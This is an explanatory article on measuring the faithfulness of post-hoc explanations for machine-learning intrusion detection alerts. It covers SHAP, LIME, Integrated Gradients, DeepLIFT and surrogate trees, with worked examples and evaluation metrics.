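# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations in intrusion detection systems

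## What does it mean for an explanation of an intrusion alert to be faithful?

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network traffic or the activity on a computer and raises alerts about suspected attacks. Widely used systems such as Snort and Suricata compare traffic with signatures, which are handwritten patterns that describe known attacks. Many newer systems instead use a detector, a model that has learned from recorded traffic what attacks, or normal connections, look like. An analyst can see why a signature raised an alert by reading the pattern that matched. A learned detector outputs only a label or a number, so engineers often run a second procedure, called an explainer, which produces a list of features, a rule or a sentence to explain the alert. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the detector computed, but an unfaithful explanation can still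 look sensible to the person reading it.

### From packets to an alert

An intrusion detector can have little information about the traffic it classifies. For *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on CTU-13, a public collection of botnet and ordinary traffic, and published one of its mistakes in full. The mistake involved a connection that a computer opened in August 2011 from its port 1703 to port 80, the usual port for web pages. (A port is a number that steers traffic to a particular program on a machine.) Capture software copied the packets, and other software reduced them to a summary record of the connection, called a flow. The flow has twelve features, including the start time, the protocol, the connection state, the duration (8.96 seconds), the number of packets (8), the total bytes (492) and the bytes sent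 by the source (186). It does not include the contents of the packets. The detector accepts only numbers, so the connection state is encoded as 54 and the protocol as 0.

The detector was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It used the twelve numbers to compute a probability that the flow was malicious, and the probability was high enough for it to label the flow malicious, although the flow was benign. In a live system, an alert would appear in a security operations centre, where analysts monitor an organisation's network. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a centre at Tallinn University of Technology receives the signature text, a count of alerts, the protocol, and the addresses and ports on both sides from Suricata.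 A learned detector can supply all of these except the signature text, which gives the reason for an alert.

The gradient boosting machine is a supervised classifier, which means it was trained on labelled flows. Some classifiers label traffic only as "benign" or "attack", while others name a class such as denial of service. In both cases, the label is one of the classes in the training data. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) argue in *Kitsune* that nobody can collect every kind of malicious traffic in advance. Their system, also called Kitsune, is an anomaly detector. It learns from normal traffic alone and scores how far new traffic departs from it, without naming an attack.

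Kitsune examines packets rather than finished flows. For each packet it computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines: 23 statistics over each of five time windows, from a tenth of a second to a minute. It splits them into small groups and feeds each group to an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its inputs through a narrow middle layer and tries to reproduce them. For inputs x and reproduced values y, the error is

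RMSE(x, y) = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n ),

where n is the number of inputs. A last autoencoder takes all these errors as its own inputs, and its error is the anomaly score. Kitsune raises an alert when the score goes above φβ, where φ is the largest score from the training period and β, at least 1, is a sensitivity setting.

An explanation of a classifier's label is about why a flow was labelled "denial of service" instead of "benign", but an explanation of a Kitsune alert is only about what drove up an error. The statistic with the largest error may not be the cause, because each reproduced value depends on all the inputs in its group, and one odd input can spoil the reproduction of the others.

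### What analysts do with a reason

Analysts have little time for any single alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that they process tens of thousands a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. They sort alerts into high and low priority and pick out the false alarms. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which draws on researchers' work inside a security centre, found that this sorting was frequent and repetitive but that the final decision still depended on human judgment and knowledge of the organisation.

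An explanation can influence whether an analyst dismisses an alert, investigates it or blocks the traffic. If the explanation attributes the alert to a backup server's nightly traffic, the analyst will probably dismiss it, and may miss an intrusion if the detector was reacting to something else. An analyst who investigates will start with the features listed in the explanation, and may spend an hour searching the wrong logs if those features are wrong. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts blocking among the actions with serious consequences that require operators to know why the system flagged a flow. A block based on the wrong reason may cut off a customer without stopping the attacker.

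Unfaithful rules do the most lasting damage because they stay in use after the alert that prompted them. Nadeem and colleagues describe a system that extracts rules from a neural network and uses them to classify later incidents. If those rules misdescribe the network, the error carries over to the classification of every later incident. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation are not equally harmful. An unfaithful explanation that leads an analyst to dismiss a real attack can therefore do far more harm than one that makes the analyst investigate a false alarm.

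Nadeem and colleagues separate a model's users, such as analysts, from its designers, who look at explanations to find out whether the detector relies on features it should not use. An analyst can sometimes use an explanation that is true of the attack but false of the detector, but an engineer who wants to repair the detector needs a faithful one.

### Built-in and post-hoc, local and global

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) classifies explanations by their source and scope. A built-in explanation is part of the detector itself, as in a decision tree short enough to read, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished detector. Either kind can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the detector's behaviour as a whole. A complete decision tree is a built-in global explanation,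 and the path that one flow takes through it is a built-in local one. A post-hoc global explanation may be a surrogate, which is a simple model, such as a small tree, that engineers train to imitate the detector. A post-hoc local explanation is often a set of attributions, which are numbers meant to measure how much each feature of the flow contributed to the output.

Yang and colleagues treat built-in explanations as fully faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reject this as a general principle and argue that claims of built-in interpretability must be verified. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside some neural networks. Researchers had read these weights as showing what was important to the network's output, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. Looking at each system's design mostly resolves the disagreement.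 IDSForge, built by Fu and colleagues, runs the same rules it displays, so those rules cannot misrepresent how it detects intrusions. Attention weights are only part of a longer calculation. Post-hoc explanations, local or global, are approximations and are not guaranteed to be faithful.

### The port and the time-to-live

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

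Every packet on the internet carries a time-to-live value. The sending operating system sets it to a default, commonly 64 on Linux and Mac, 128 on Windows and 255 on some network hardware, and each hop lowers it by one. The value on arrival therefore indicates what kind of machine sent the packet and how far away it was (Atif and Ali, 2026, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*), but it carries no information about intent. In UNSW-NB15, a widely used dataset, different machines generated the benign traffic and the attacks. A detector can therefore score well there by recognising the machine, and *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2021) found that detection using one time-to-live feature alone was nearly as good as detection using the full set of features.

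Suppose a detector has learned to recognize attacks by their time-to-live, because packets from the attacking machine in its test network arrive with a value of 254 and all others with 62. A new flow arrives with the value 254, bound for port 3389, which Windows remote desktop uses. The detector scores it 0.97, and the explainer attributes most of the score to the port. An analyst would find this plausible, since attackers often target remote desktop servers that face the internet. But if only the port is changed, to 443, the score stays at 0.97. If the port is restored and the time-to-live is set to 62, the score drops to 0.04. The explanation is unfaithful because it attributes most of the score to the port when the detector relied on the time-to-live.

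This mistake could arise if only the attacking machine used port 3389 in the test network. The port and the time-to-live would then always change together in the records, and an explainer that draws on those records would have trouble working out how much each contributed to the alert. An analyst who blocks port 3389 because of the explanation locks out the company's own administrators and doesn't stop an attacker who uses another port. Meanwhile, the detector keeps flagging harmless traffic from equipment that starts its time-to-live at 255 and missing attacks from ordinary Linux machines, and nobody looks for the fault because the explanation didn't reveal it.

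If the explanation for the same detector instead lists the time-to-live of 254, the analyst will probably see little use in it, because a time-to-live value is not a means of attack. But this explanation is faithful, and it is more useful to the engineer than the first one because it shows that the detector is recognising a machine rather than an attack.

Nadeem and colleagues found a similar case in practice. Their detector classified a malicious flow to port 3389, the remote desktop port, as benign. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, showed that the port had pushed the score strongly towards benign, the opposite of what security experience would suggest. In the training data, CTU-13, the hosts that use remote desktop are mostly benign, so the explanation seems to have been faithful even though it looked odd.

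If a detector does rely on the port and its explanation lists the port, the analyst sees the same screen as in the misleading case. The analyst cannot tell the two cases apart by knowing about attacks; someone has to change the detector's inputs and watch the output. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgment kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. People who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

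An explanation can be correct about the attack and still be unfaithful to the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that a model may reach the right conclusion by a different route from the one a correct explanation describes. In the Tallinn study, Kalakoti and colleagues partly observe this distinction. They asked analysts which five features matter most for an alert's importance, and scored the explanations' agreement with that list as "reliability", separately from faithfulness. They also conclude that close agreement validates the explanation methods, which is harder to accept because agreement with analysts is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

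### Stability, usefulness and accuracy

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same over repeated runs or small changes of input. Many researchers assume that similar flows with similar scores should receive similar explanations, so they count instability against an explainer. Stability is much weaker evidence in an explainer's favour, because one that returned "destination port" for every alert would be perfectly stable and carry no information about the detector. Sometimes an explanation should change when the input does. Nadeem and colleagues took a benign flow that their detector rated 65 percent likely to be malicious and moved its start time back by four weeks. The detector then rated it 94 percent likely to be benign. An explainer that gave the same reasons for both versions would fail to show that the start time had changed the detector's verdict.

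An explanation that improves users' results is easy to mistake for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these explanations because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier decided. Explanations of intrusion alerts could help analysts in the same way without being faithful. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a Kitsune alert that covered all 115 statistics might help nobody. Little is known about how much explanations help analysts in practice. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14 percent of the literature they reviewed, with a median of eight participants.

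Faithfulness is also separate from the detector's accuracy, which concerns whether it classified the flow correctly. A wrong decision can have a faithful explanation, as the missed flow to port 3389 probably did. Faithfulness and accuracy are easiest to confuse when the explanation comes from a surrogate model. Fidelity, the part of faithfulness that concerns matching outputs, is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the detector's. Comparing the surrogate's outputs with the true labels instead measures how well it detects attacks.

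Strict faithfulness may be impossible for any explanation short enough to read. Such an explanation leaves out most of the computation, so it will disagree with the system on some inputs. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of treating it as all or nothing. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) show that the degree depends on the data the system encounters in use. They note that an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, if an intrusion detector uses both the port and the time-to-live, an explanation that mentions only the port would lose little faithfulness on a network where every packet arrives with the same time-to-live, but a great deal on one where the values differ.

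Researchers have no agreed way to decide which short summary of a detector's computation is the right one, even though an engineer can log every multiplication inside it. They therefore use proxies for faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

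### Datasets that recur

Most tests of explanations for intrusion alerts use a handful of public datasets.

- NSL-KDD, from the University of New Brunswick (UNB), is a version of the older KDD'99 data without its many duplicate records; KDD'99 derives from traffic simulated in 1998, in which, according to fkie-cad's *kdd cup 1999*, the time-to-live alone often gave attacks away.
- UNSW-NB15, which UNSW generated in a laboratory in Canberra, mixes normal activity with nine types of synthetic attack in about 2.5 million records.
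- CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, covers five days of simulated traffic, with attacks such as brute force, denial of service and botnets on every day but the first, as fkie-cad's *cic ids2017* describes.
- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a larger successor with seven attack scenarios and 80 features, according to fkie-cad's *cse cic ids2018*.
- Kitsune Mirai is the part of the Kitsune data that records Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and similar devices, with 115 statistics for each packet.

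## How do explanation methods produce reasons for an alert?

Most explainers change a flow's features and record how the detector's output changes. Others trace the calculation inside the detector. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) calls methods that need only inputs and outputs "black-box", and methods that read the detector's architecture and parameters "white-box". A black-box method gets more information if the detector returns a score such as 0.97 instead of only the label "attack". White-box methods often need gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. Neural networks have useful gradients, but decision trees don't, because their output stays flat and then jumps.

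### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, is a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation the features are the players and the detector's score is the payoff. The explainer needs a value v(S) for every set S of features, meaning the score when only those features are present. A detector cannot run with features missing, so the explainer fills the gaps from a baseline, a reference record that stands in for absent features. With d features, the attribution to feature i is

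φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes when the features switch from the baseline's values to the alert's values one at a time, over all possible orders.

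For example, a detector might output 1 if the packet rate is high and the SYN flag is set, and 0 otherwise. The SYN flag marks a packet that requests a new connection, and a flood of such packets is a common attack. Both conditions hold for the alert being explained. The table shows how much each feature adds to the output under two baselines.

| Order of switching | Baseline: low rate, SYN unset | Baseline: low rate, SYN set |
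|---|---|---|
| Rate, then SYN | rate 0, SYN 1 | rate 1, SYN 0 |
| SYN, then rate | rate 1, SYN 0 | rate 1, SYN 0 |
| Average | rate 0.5, SYN 0.5 | rate 1, SYN 0 |

Both bottom rows are correct Shapley values for the same alert and the same detector, but they use different baselines. With the flag unset in the baseline, the attributions explain why this traffic raised an alert when a slow flow with no connection request would not. Both features had to change to produce the alert. With the flag set, the baseline is an ordinary connection request, which differs from the alert only in its rate. The SYN attribution is then 0, but the detector still uses the flag, since clearing it would cancel the alert.

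### Choosing the baseline

An all-zeros baseline is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. In the CTU-13 flow that Nadeem and colleagues published, the protocol was encoded as 0. An all-zeros baseline would have the same protocol as that flow, so the protocol would get an attribution of 0 even if the detector depended on it heavily. A baseline of average values has a similar problem with any feature whose value equals its average.

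Many explainers use a set of background records instead of one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that filling in absent features from such a set gives the average of the Shapley values calculated with each record alone. Suppose the background for the SYN example holds ten slow flows, seven with the flag unset and three with it set. The packet rate then gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and the flag gets 0.35. Adding ten records identical to the alert would halve both numbers, even though the detector had not changed. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) picks background records that resemble the anomaly. That is sensible if those records are normal, but attributions shrink towards zero if many of them would also raise an alert.

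Explanation methods also differ in whether they account for dependence between features when they fill in the absent ones. A marginal Shapley value draws the absent features from the background data regardless of the values of the present ones. A conditional Shapley value uses the average score among records that share the present features' values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats these as separate extensions of the Shapley value, so two correct calculations for the same detector can disagree.

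The choice changes the explanation for the detector that scored flows 0.97 or 0.04 depending on the time-to-live alone. Suppose one record in ten comes from the attacking machine, and that those records, and no others, use port 3389. The average score is about 0.13, so an alert scored 0.97 is 0.84 above average, and the explanation divides that difference among the features. The marginal calculation assigns all of it to the time-to-live. The conditional calculation assigns 0.42 each to the time-to-live and the port, because either one is enough to predict the score. An analyst who saw the conditional result would reasonably conclude that the detector used the port.

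In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that specialists disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional values. Some recommend marginal values for almost all uses because using conditional ones confuses association with causation. Others prefer conditional values because the marginal calculation can run the model on inputs that never occur. Marginal values are the better choice for faithfulness in the sense used here, because they always assign zero to a feature that the detector never uses.

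### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. That is 4,096 sets for the twelve features of the CTU-13 flow, and about 4 × 10³⁴ for the 115 statistics in Kitsune. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and with it KernelSHAP, which turns the calculation into a linear regression. The explainer draws masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that mark each feature as present or absent. For each mask z it builds the corresponding input, runs the detector, and records the score. It then fits

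g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

by weighted least squares, giving each mask the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|) ],

where |z| is the number of features present and C(d, |z|) is the number of masks with that many. Masks with very few or nearly all features present count most. With twelve features, a mask with one feature present weighs 252 times as much as a mask with six. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full one, which in practice means that the fit must match the detector exactly at both.

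In the SYN example with the flag unset in the baseline, the two remaining masks both give an output of 0. The regression must keep both attributions as close to 0 as it can while making them sum to 1, so it returns 0.5 for each, which matches the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression always returns the Shapley values if it covers every mask. With many features, KernelSHAP can only sample the masks, so its results are estimates and can vary between runs. For detectors built from trees, Sarpong and Commey describe a faster procedure, TreeSHAP, that uses the tree structure to compute the values exactly.

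Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional averages, but they usually assume that features are independent when computing it, which leads to the marginal calculation. "SHAP values" in a report on a detector can therefore be conditional or marginal, unless the report names the value function and the background data.

KernelSHAP needs only a numerical output, so it can be used on almost any detector. It returns a signed number for each feature, and these numbers add up to the detector's score minus the baseline score, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because an explainer that swapped the attributions of the port and the time-to-live would still get the sum right. A stronger claim would be that each number equals the average effect of switching that feature, given a stated baseline and a stated method for filling in absent features.

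### LIME

LIME also fits a linear model to a detector's answers, but it aims to describe the detector's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with examples from text and images, where the explainer deletes words or greys out patches. For a flow, the explainer makes altered copies by replacing some of the features. It runs the detector on each copy z, weights the copy by its closeness to the original flow x, and chooses the linear model g that minimises

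Σ_z exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )²,

where f is the detector's output, D is a distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the copy keeps. To keep the explanation short, the method first selects at most K features and then fits their coefficients. An analyst might see five features with positive or negative weights.

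The width σ affects the result. Suppose LIME samples the four combinations of rate and SYN flag equally often and uses the Euclidean distance between masks. With σ = 1, each feature's coefficient is 0.73 and the linear model predicts 0.93 for the alert. With a very wide σ, each coefficient is 0.5 and the prediction falls to 0.75, although the detector's output is 1. Lundberg and Lee attribute the difference between LIME and SHAP to these settings, which LIME's designers chose by rule of thumb and which do not generally recover Shapley values.

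For LIME, faithfulness means what Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity, the match between the linear model and the detector in the neighbourhood of the flow. The explainer can estimate it from the altered copies and show it beside the explanation. A poor match is a useful warning, because the detector may be too nonlinear near the flow for any linear model to describe it faithfully. How informative a good match is depends on the copies, since they define the neighbourhood. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists many variants that change how LIME draws or weights the copies, or what simple model it fits. Some use a tree instead of the linear model.

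### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

An explainer with access to a neural network's gradients can avoid testing thousands of feature combinations. The simplest approach takes the gradient at the alert, but this fails when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears not to matter, though it produced the whole output.

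Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice the explainer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so a mismatch in the total shows that it used too few points.

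A single unit of a neural network can apply the rule about packet rate and SYN by outputting max(0, r + s − 1), where r is 1 for a high rate, s is 1 for a set flag, and each is 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients scores each feature by averaging its gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplying by the feature's change. From a baseline of r = s = 0 to an alert at r = s = 1, both gradients are 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, so each feature gets 0.5. From a baseline of r = 0 and s = 1, the rate gets 1 and the flag gets 0, because the flag never changes. These scores match the Shapley values and depend on the baseline in the same way. The first line also passes through a half-set flag, a value that no packet can have.

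Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same score. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in score to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the change equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

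DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), uses finite differences instead of gradients. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline called the reference input, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. Working back from the output, it then divides each difference among the inputs that caused it. At each step it computes a multiplier, which is the contribution of an input's difference to the output's difference, divided by the input's difference. It combines these multipliers much as the chain rule combines derivatives.

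In the SYN network, the sum r + s − 1 goes from −1 at the reference to 1 at the alert, a change of 2, while the output goes from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule therefore gives that step a multiplier of 1/2. Each feature contributed 1 to the change in the sum, so each gets 0.5. In other networks, the rule can hide an input's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues show that when a network of ordinary units computes the smaller of two inputs, the rule gives all the credit to one of them. They designed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to reveal such hidden inputs.

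DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass after its forward passes, so it suits a busy network better than methods that need hundreds of gradient calls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different attributions for two neural networks that produce identical outputs for every input. If faithfulness concerns only how outputs depend on inputs, at least one of those explanations must be wrong. The objection is weaker if faithfulness includes the steps inside the neural network, because the two networks compute their outputs differently. But DeepLIFT's multipliers come from chosen rules, so they summarize those steps rather than record them.

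Arreche and Abdallah regard white-box methods as more reliable because they use the model itself rather than an approximation. The SYN network is a reason for caution, because an explainer with complete access to it still returns either 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0, depending on the baseline someone chose.

### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree describes the detector as a whole instead of one alert. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built TRUSTEE, which extracts such a tree from any detector. It needs the detector's training records and its predictions, which may be labels or numbers, but no gradients. It starts by replacing the true labels in the training data with the detector's own outputs, so that the tree will learn to copy the detector, mistakes included. An inner loop then repeats four steps:

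1. Draw M records at random and split them into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a decision tree on the training part.
3. Run the tree on the test part and find the records on which it disagrees with the detector.
4. Query the detector on those records and add them, with its answers, to the dataset, so that later rounds are likelier to include the hard cases.

After N rounds, TRUSTEE keeps the tree with the highest fidelity. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive labels that match the detector's with the share of the detector's positives that the tree also labels positive. For numerical outputs, they use R², the share of the variation in the detector's outputs that the tree reproduces.

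The winning tree can have thousands of nodes, so TRUSTEE prunes it. Every branch from the root to a leaf is a rule, such as "if the time-to-live is above 200 and the packet count is below 10, then attack". Top-k pruning keeps the k branches that classify the most records. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smaller branches often reflect overfitting to quirks of particular training records. Pruning them is reasonable for an engineer looking for a shortcut that affects most decisions, but less helpful to an analyst investigating a rare kind of attack, because a rule that covers a few hundred flows among millions may be among the first pruned.

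An outer loop repeats the whole process S times, producing one pruned tree each time. TRUSTEE compares every pair of trees by how often they make the same decision, and returns the tree with the highest average agreement. This reduces the risk of returning a tree shaped by an unlucky sample, but it cannot correct an error that all the trees share.

For a surrogate, faithfulness naturally means fidelity, but fidelity measures only whether the surrogate's outputs match the detector's, not whether the two share the same reasons. If the port and the time-to-live always change together in the training data, a tree that splits on the port will match every output of a detector that uses only the time-to-live. The tree will have perfect fidelity even though its rule is wrong about the detector. Only records in which one feature changes without the other can expose the mistake.

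### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the flow that the detector would label benign, with as few changes as possible. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, generate such flows with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic records. Gradients from a classifier steer the model towards the benign label, while a penalty keeps its output close to the original flow. Other counterfactual methods need only labels. One query can check whether the detector labels the new flow benign, but it cannot show that a smaller change would have failed. An alert may also have several counterfactuals. For the SYN alert, either lowering the rate or clearing the flag changes the label to benign, but neither counterfactual alone shows that the detector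 requires both features to raise the alert.

### Adapting detectors that return only a score or a label

Explanation software is often designed for ordinary classifiers. Kumar and Thing (2024) had to adapt several published detectors before they could explain them, because the tools called a standard function that returns a prediction for each record, and LIME also required a probability for each class. HELAD returned anomaly scores instead of labels, and ENIDrift worked on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model has learned to use in place of the original features. Even a perfectly faithful attribution to one number in an embedding doesn't help an analyst until someone links that number back to the traffic.

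A threshold like Kitsune's turns an anomaly score into a label. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on normal training data. The explanation software will then run, but it explains the label, and the reasons for the label can differ from the reasons for the score. Suppose feature A adds 6 to an anomaly score and feature B adds 4, starting from a baseline of 0. The Shapley values for the score are 6 and 4. With a threshold of 5, only A can raise the alert alone, so the values for the label are 1 and 0. With a threshold of 9, the alert requires both features, so each gets 0.5.

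An explainer can instead work on the score directly. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) does this for an autoencoder that monitors signals from a nuclear reactor. The framework replaces a signal with its normal behaviour, recomputes the reconstruction error, and uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference among the signals. The same approach would suit Kitsune, where one odd statistic can distort the reconstruction of neighbouring statistics, because the explainer measures each input's effect on the whole error, not just on that input's own reconstruction error.

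A detector that returns only labels is harder to explain with attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues allow LIME to treat a label as the number 0 or 1. But if the flow lies well inside the region that the detector classifies as an attack, every nearby copy gets the same label, and LIME returns a coefficient of zero for every feature. These zeros accurately describe the neighbourhood but give the analyst no reason for the alert. Drawing copies from further away will eventually produce some benign labels, but the explanation then describes how the detector treats flows that are increasingly unlike the one that raised the alert.

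## How is faithfulness measured?

Researchers have no true explanation of an alert to compare against, so they test whether the detector's outputs are consistent with the explanation given. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which compares definitions from the literature, describes two approaches. If the explanation can produce its own outputs, as a surrogate tree can, researchers measure how closely these match the detector's. If the explanation is a set of attributions, they change the features ranked as important, or all the others, and measure how much the detector's score changes.

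In the formulas below, f(x) is the detector's score for a flow x, and S is a set of features. x∖S is the flow with the features in S replaced by other values, and x[S] is the flow with all features except those in S replaced. Sₖ is the set of the k features with the highest attributions.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked feature, then the top two, then the top three, and records the detector's score each time. The score should fall quickly if the explanation has found the features that the detector relied on. After L steps, the average height of the curve is

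Deletion = [ f(x∖S₀) + f(x∖S₁) + … + f(x∖S_L) ] / (L + 1),

and lower is better. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced, restores them in order of rank, and averages f(x[Sₖ]), so higher is better. Some researchers instead report the average drop, f(x) − f(x∖Sₖ), as the "area over the perturbation curve", where higher is also better.

Security researchers often call the deletion curve "descriptive accuracy". Warnecke, Arp and colleagues introduced the term in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), where they set the top k features to zero and record the remaining score for the original class. The name is confusing because a better explanation gives a lower descriptive accuracy.

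Suppose the detector that scored a flow 0.97 when its time-to-live was 254 and 0.04 when it was 62 has three features but uses only time-to-live.

| Order in the explanation | Scores after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live, port, packet count | 0.97, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Port, time-to-live, packet count | 0.97, 0.97, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
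| Port, packet count, time-to-live | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The explanation in the second row did no better than a random ordering of the features. Its deletion score of 0.51 is well below the starting score of 0.97, but it equals the average over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey therefore compare both curves with a random ordering. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) compare all their measures with the results for random attributions. Without such a control, a deletion score mostly reflects how easily the detector's output changes when features are removed.

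*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two curves by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.47, 0 and −0.47 for the three rows. Spieker and colleagues remove the most relevant features first, then start again with the least relevant first, and compare the drops. The two methods give the same number if they use the same replacement values, because removing the least relevant features first produces the same flows as the insertion test, in reverse order.

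These curves measure only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. An explanation that gave the time-to-live 0.91 of the credit and one that gave it 0.35 would get the same score if both ranked all the features in the same order.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Analysts often see only a short list of features. Two measures, first used on text classifiers, test such a list as a whole. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), who compare them with other measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, they amount to

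Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖S)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x[S]).

Comprehensiveness is high when the score drops sharply without the listed features. Sufficiency is low when the listed features alone keep the score high. For the time-to-live detector, a list containing only the time-to-live has a comprehensiveness of 0.93 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible values. A list containing only the port has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.93.

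It is easy to confuse whether a high or a low sufficiency score is better. Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025) use both measures in *PROVEX*, which explains alerts from a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph whose edges are actions between processes and files. Their method section treats high sufficiency as good and gives 0.8 as an example of a strong result. Their experiments section defines sufficiency as a difference, as above, and treats low values as good, but the evaluation after it treats high values as good again. Readers therefore need the formula to tell whether a sufficiency of 0.8 is good or bad.

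A list of every feature gets a perfect result on both measures, so comparisons are fair only between lists of the same length. The measures also don't detect unnecessary features in a list. For example, adding the port to a list that already includes the time-to-live doesn't change either result.

### Faithfulness correlation and monotonicity

Faithfulness correlation tests the numbers as well as the order. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, reason that when someone replaces a group of features, the score should drop in proportion to the sum of their attributions. They draw many random groups S of one fixed size and compute

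Faithfulness correlation = corr( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , f(x) − f(x∖S) ),

where φᵢ is the attribution to feature i. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 means that attributions and drops have no linear relationship, and a negative value means that the features with the highest attributions tend to matter least. Bhatt and colleagues warn that sampling only some of the groups may give an inaccurate estimate.

Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change a correlation. Neither does adding a constant to every attribution, because all the groups are the same size. An explanation could therefore assign importance to features that the detector never uses and still score 1. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues also examine, is stricter. It is the average squared difference between the drop predicted from the attributions and the actual drop, so 0 is perfect and inflated attributions raise the score.

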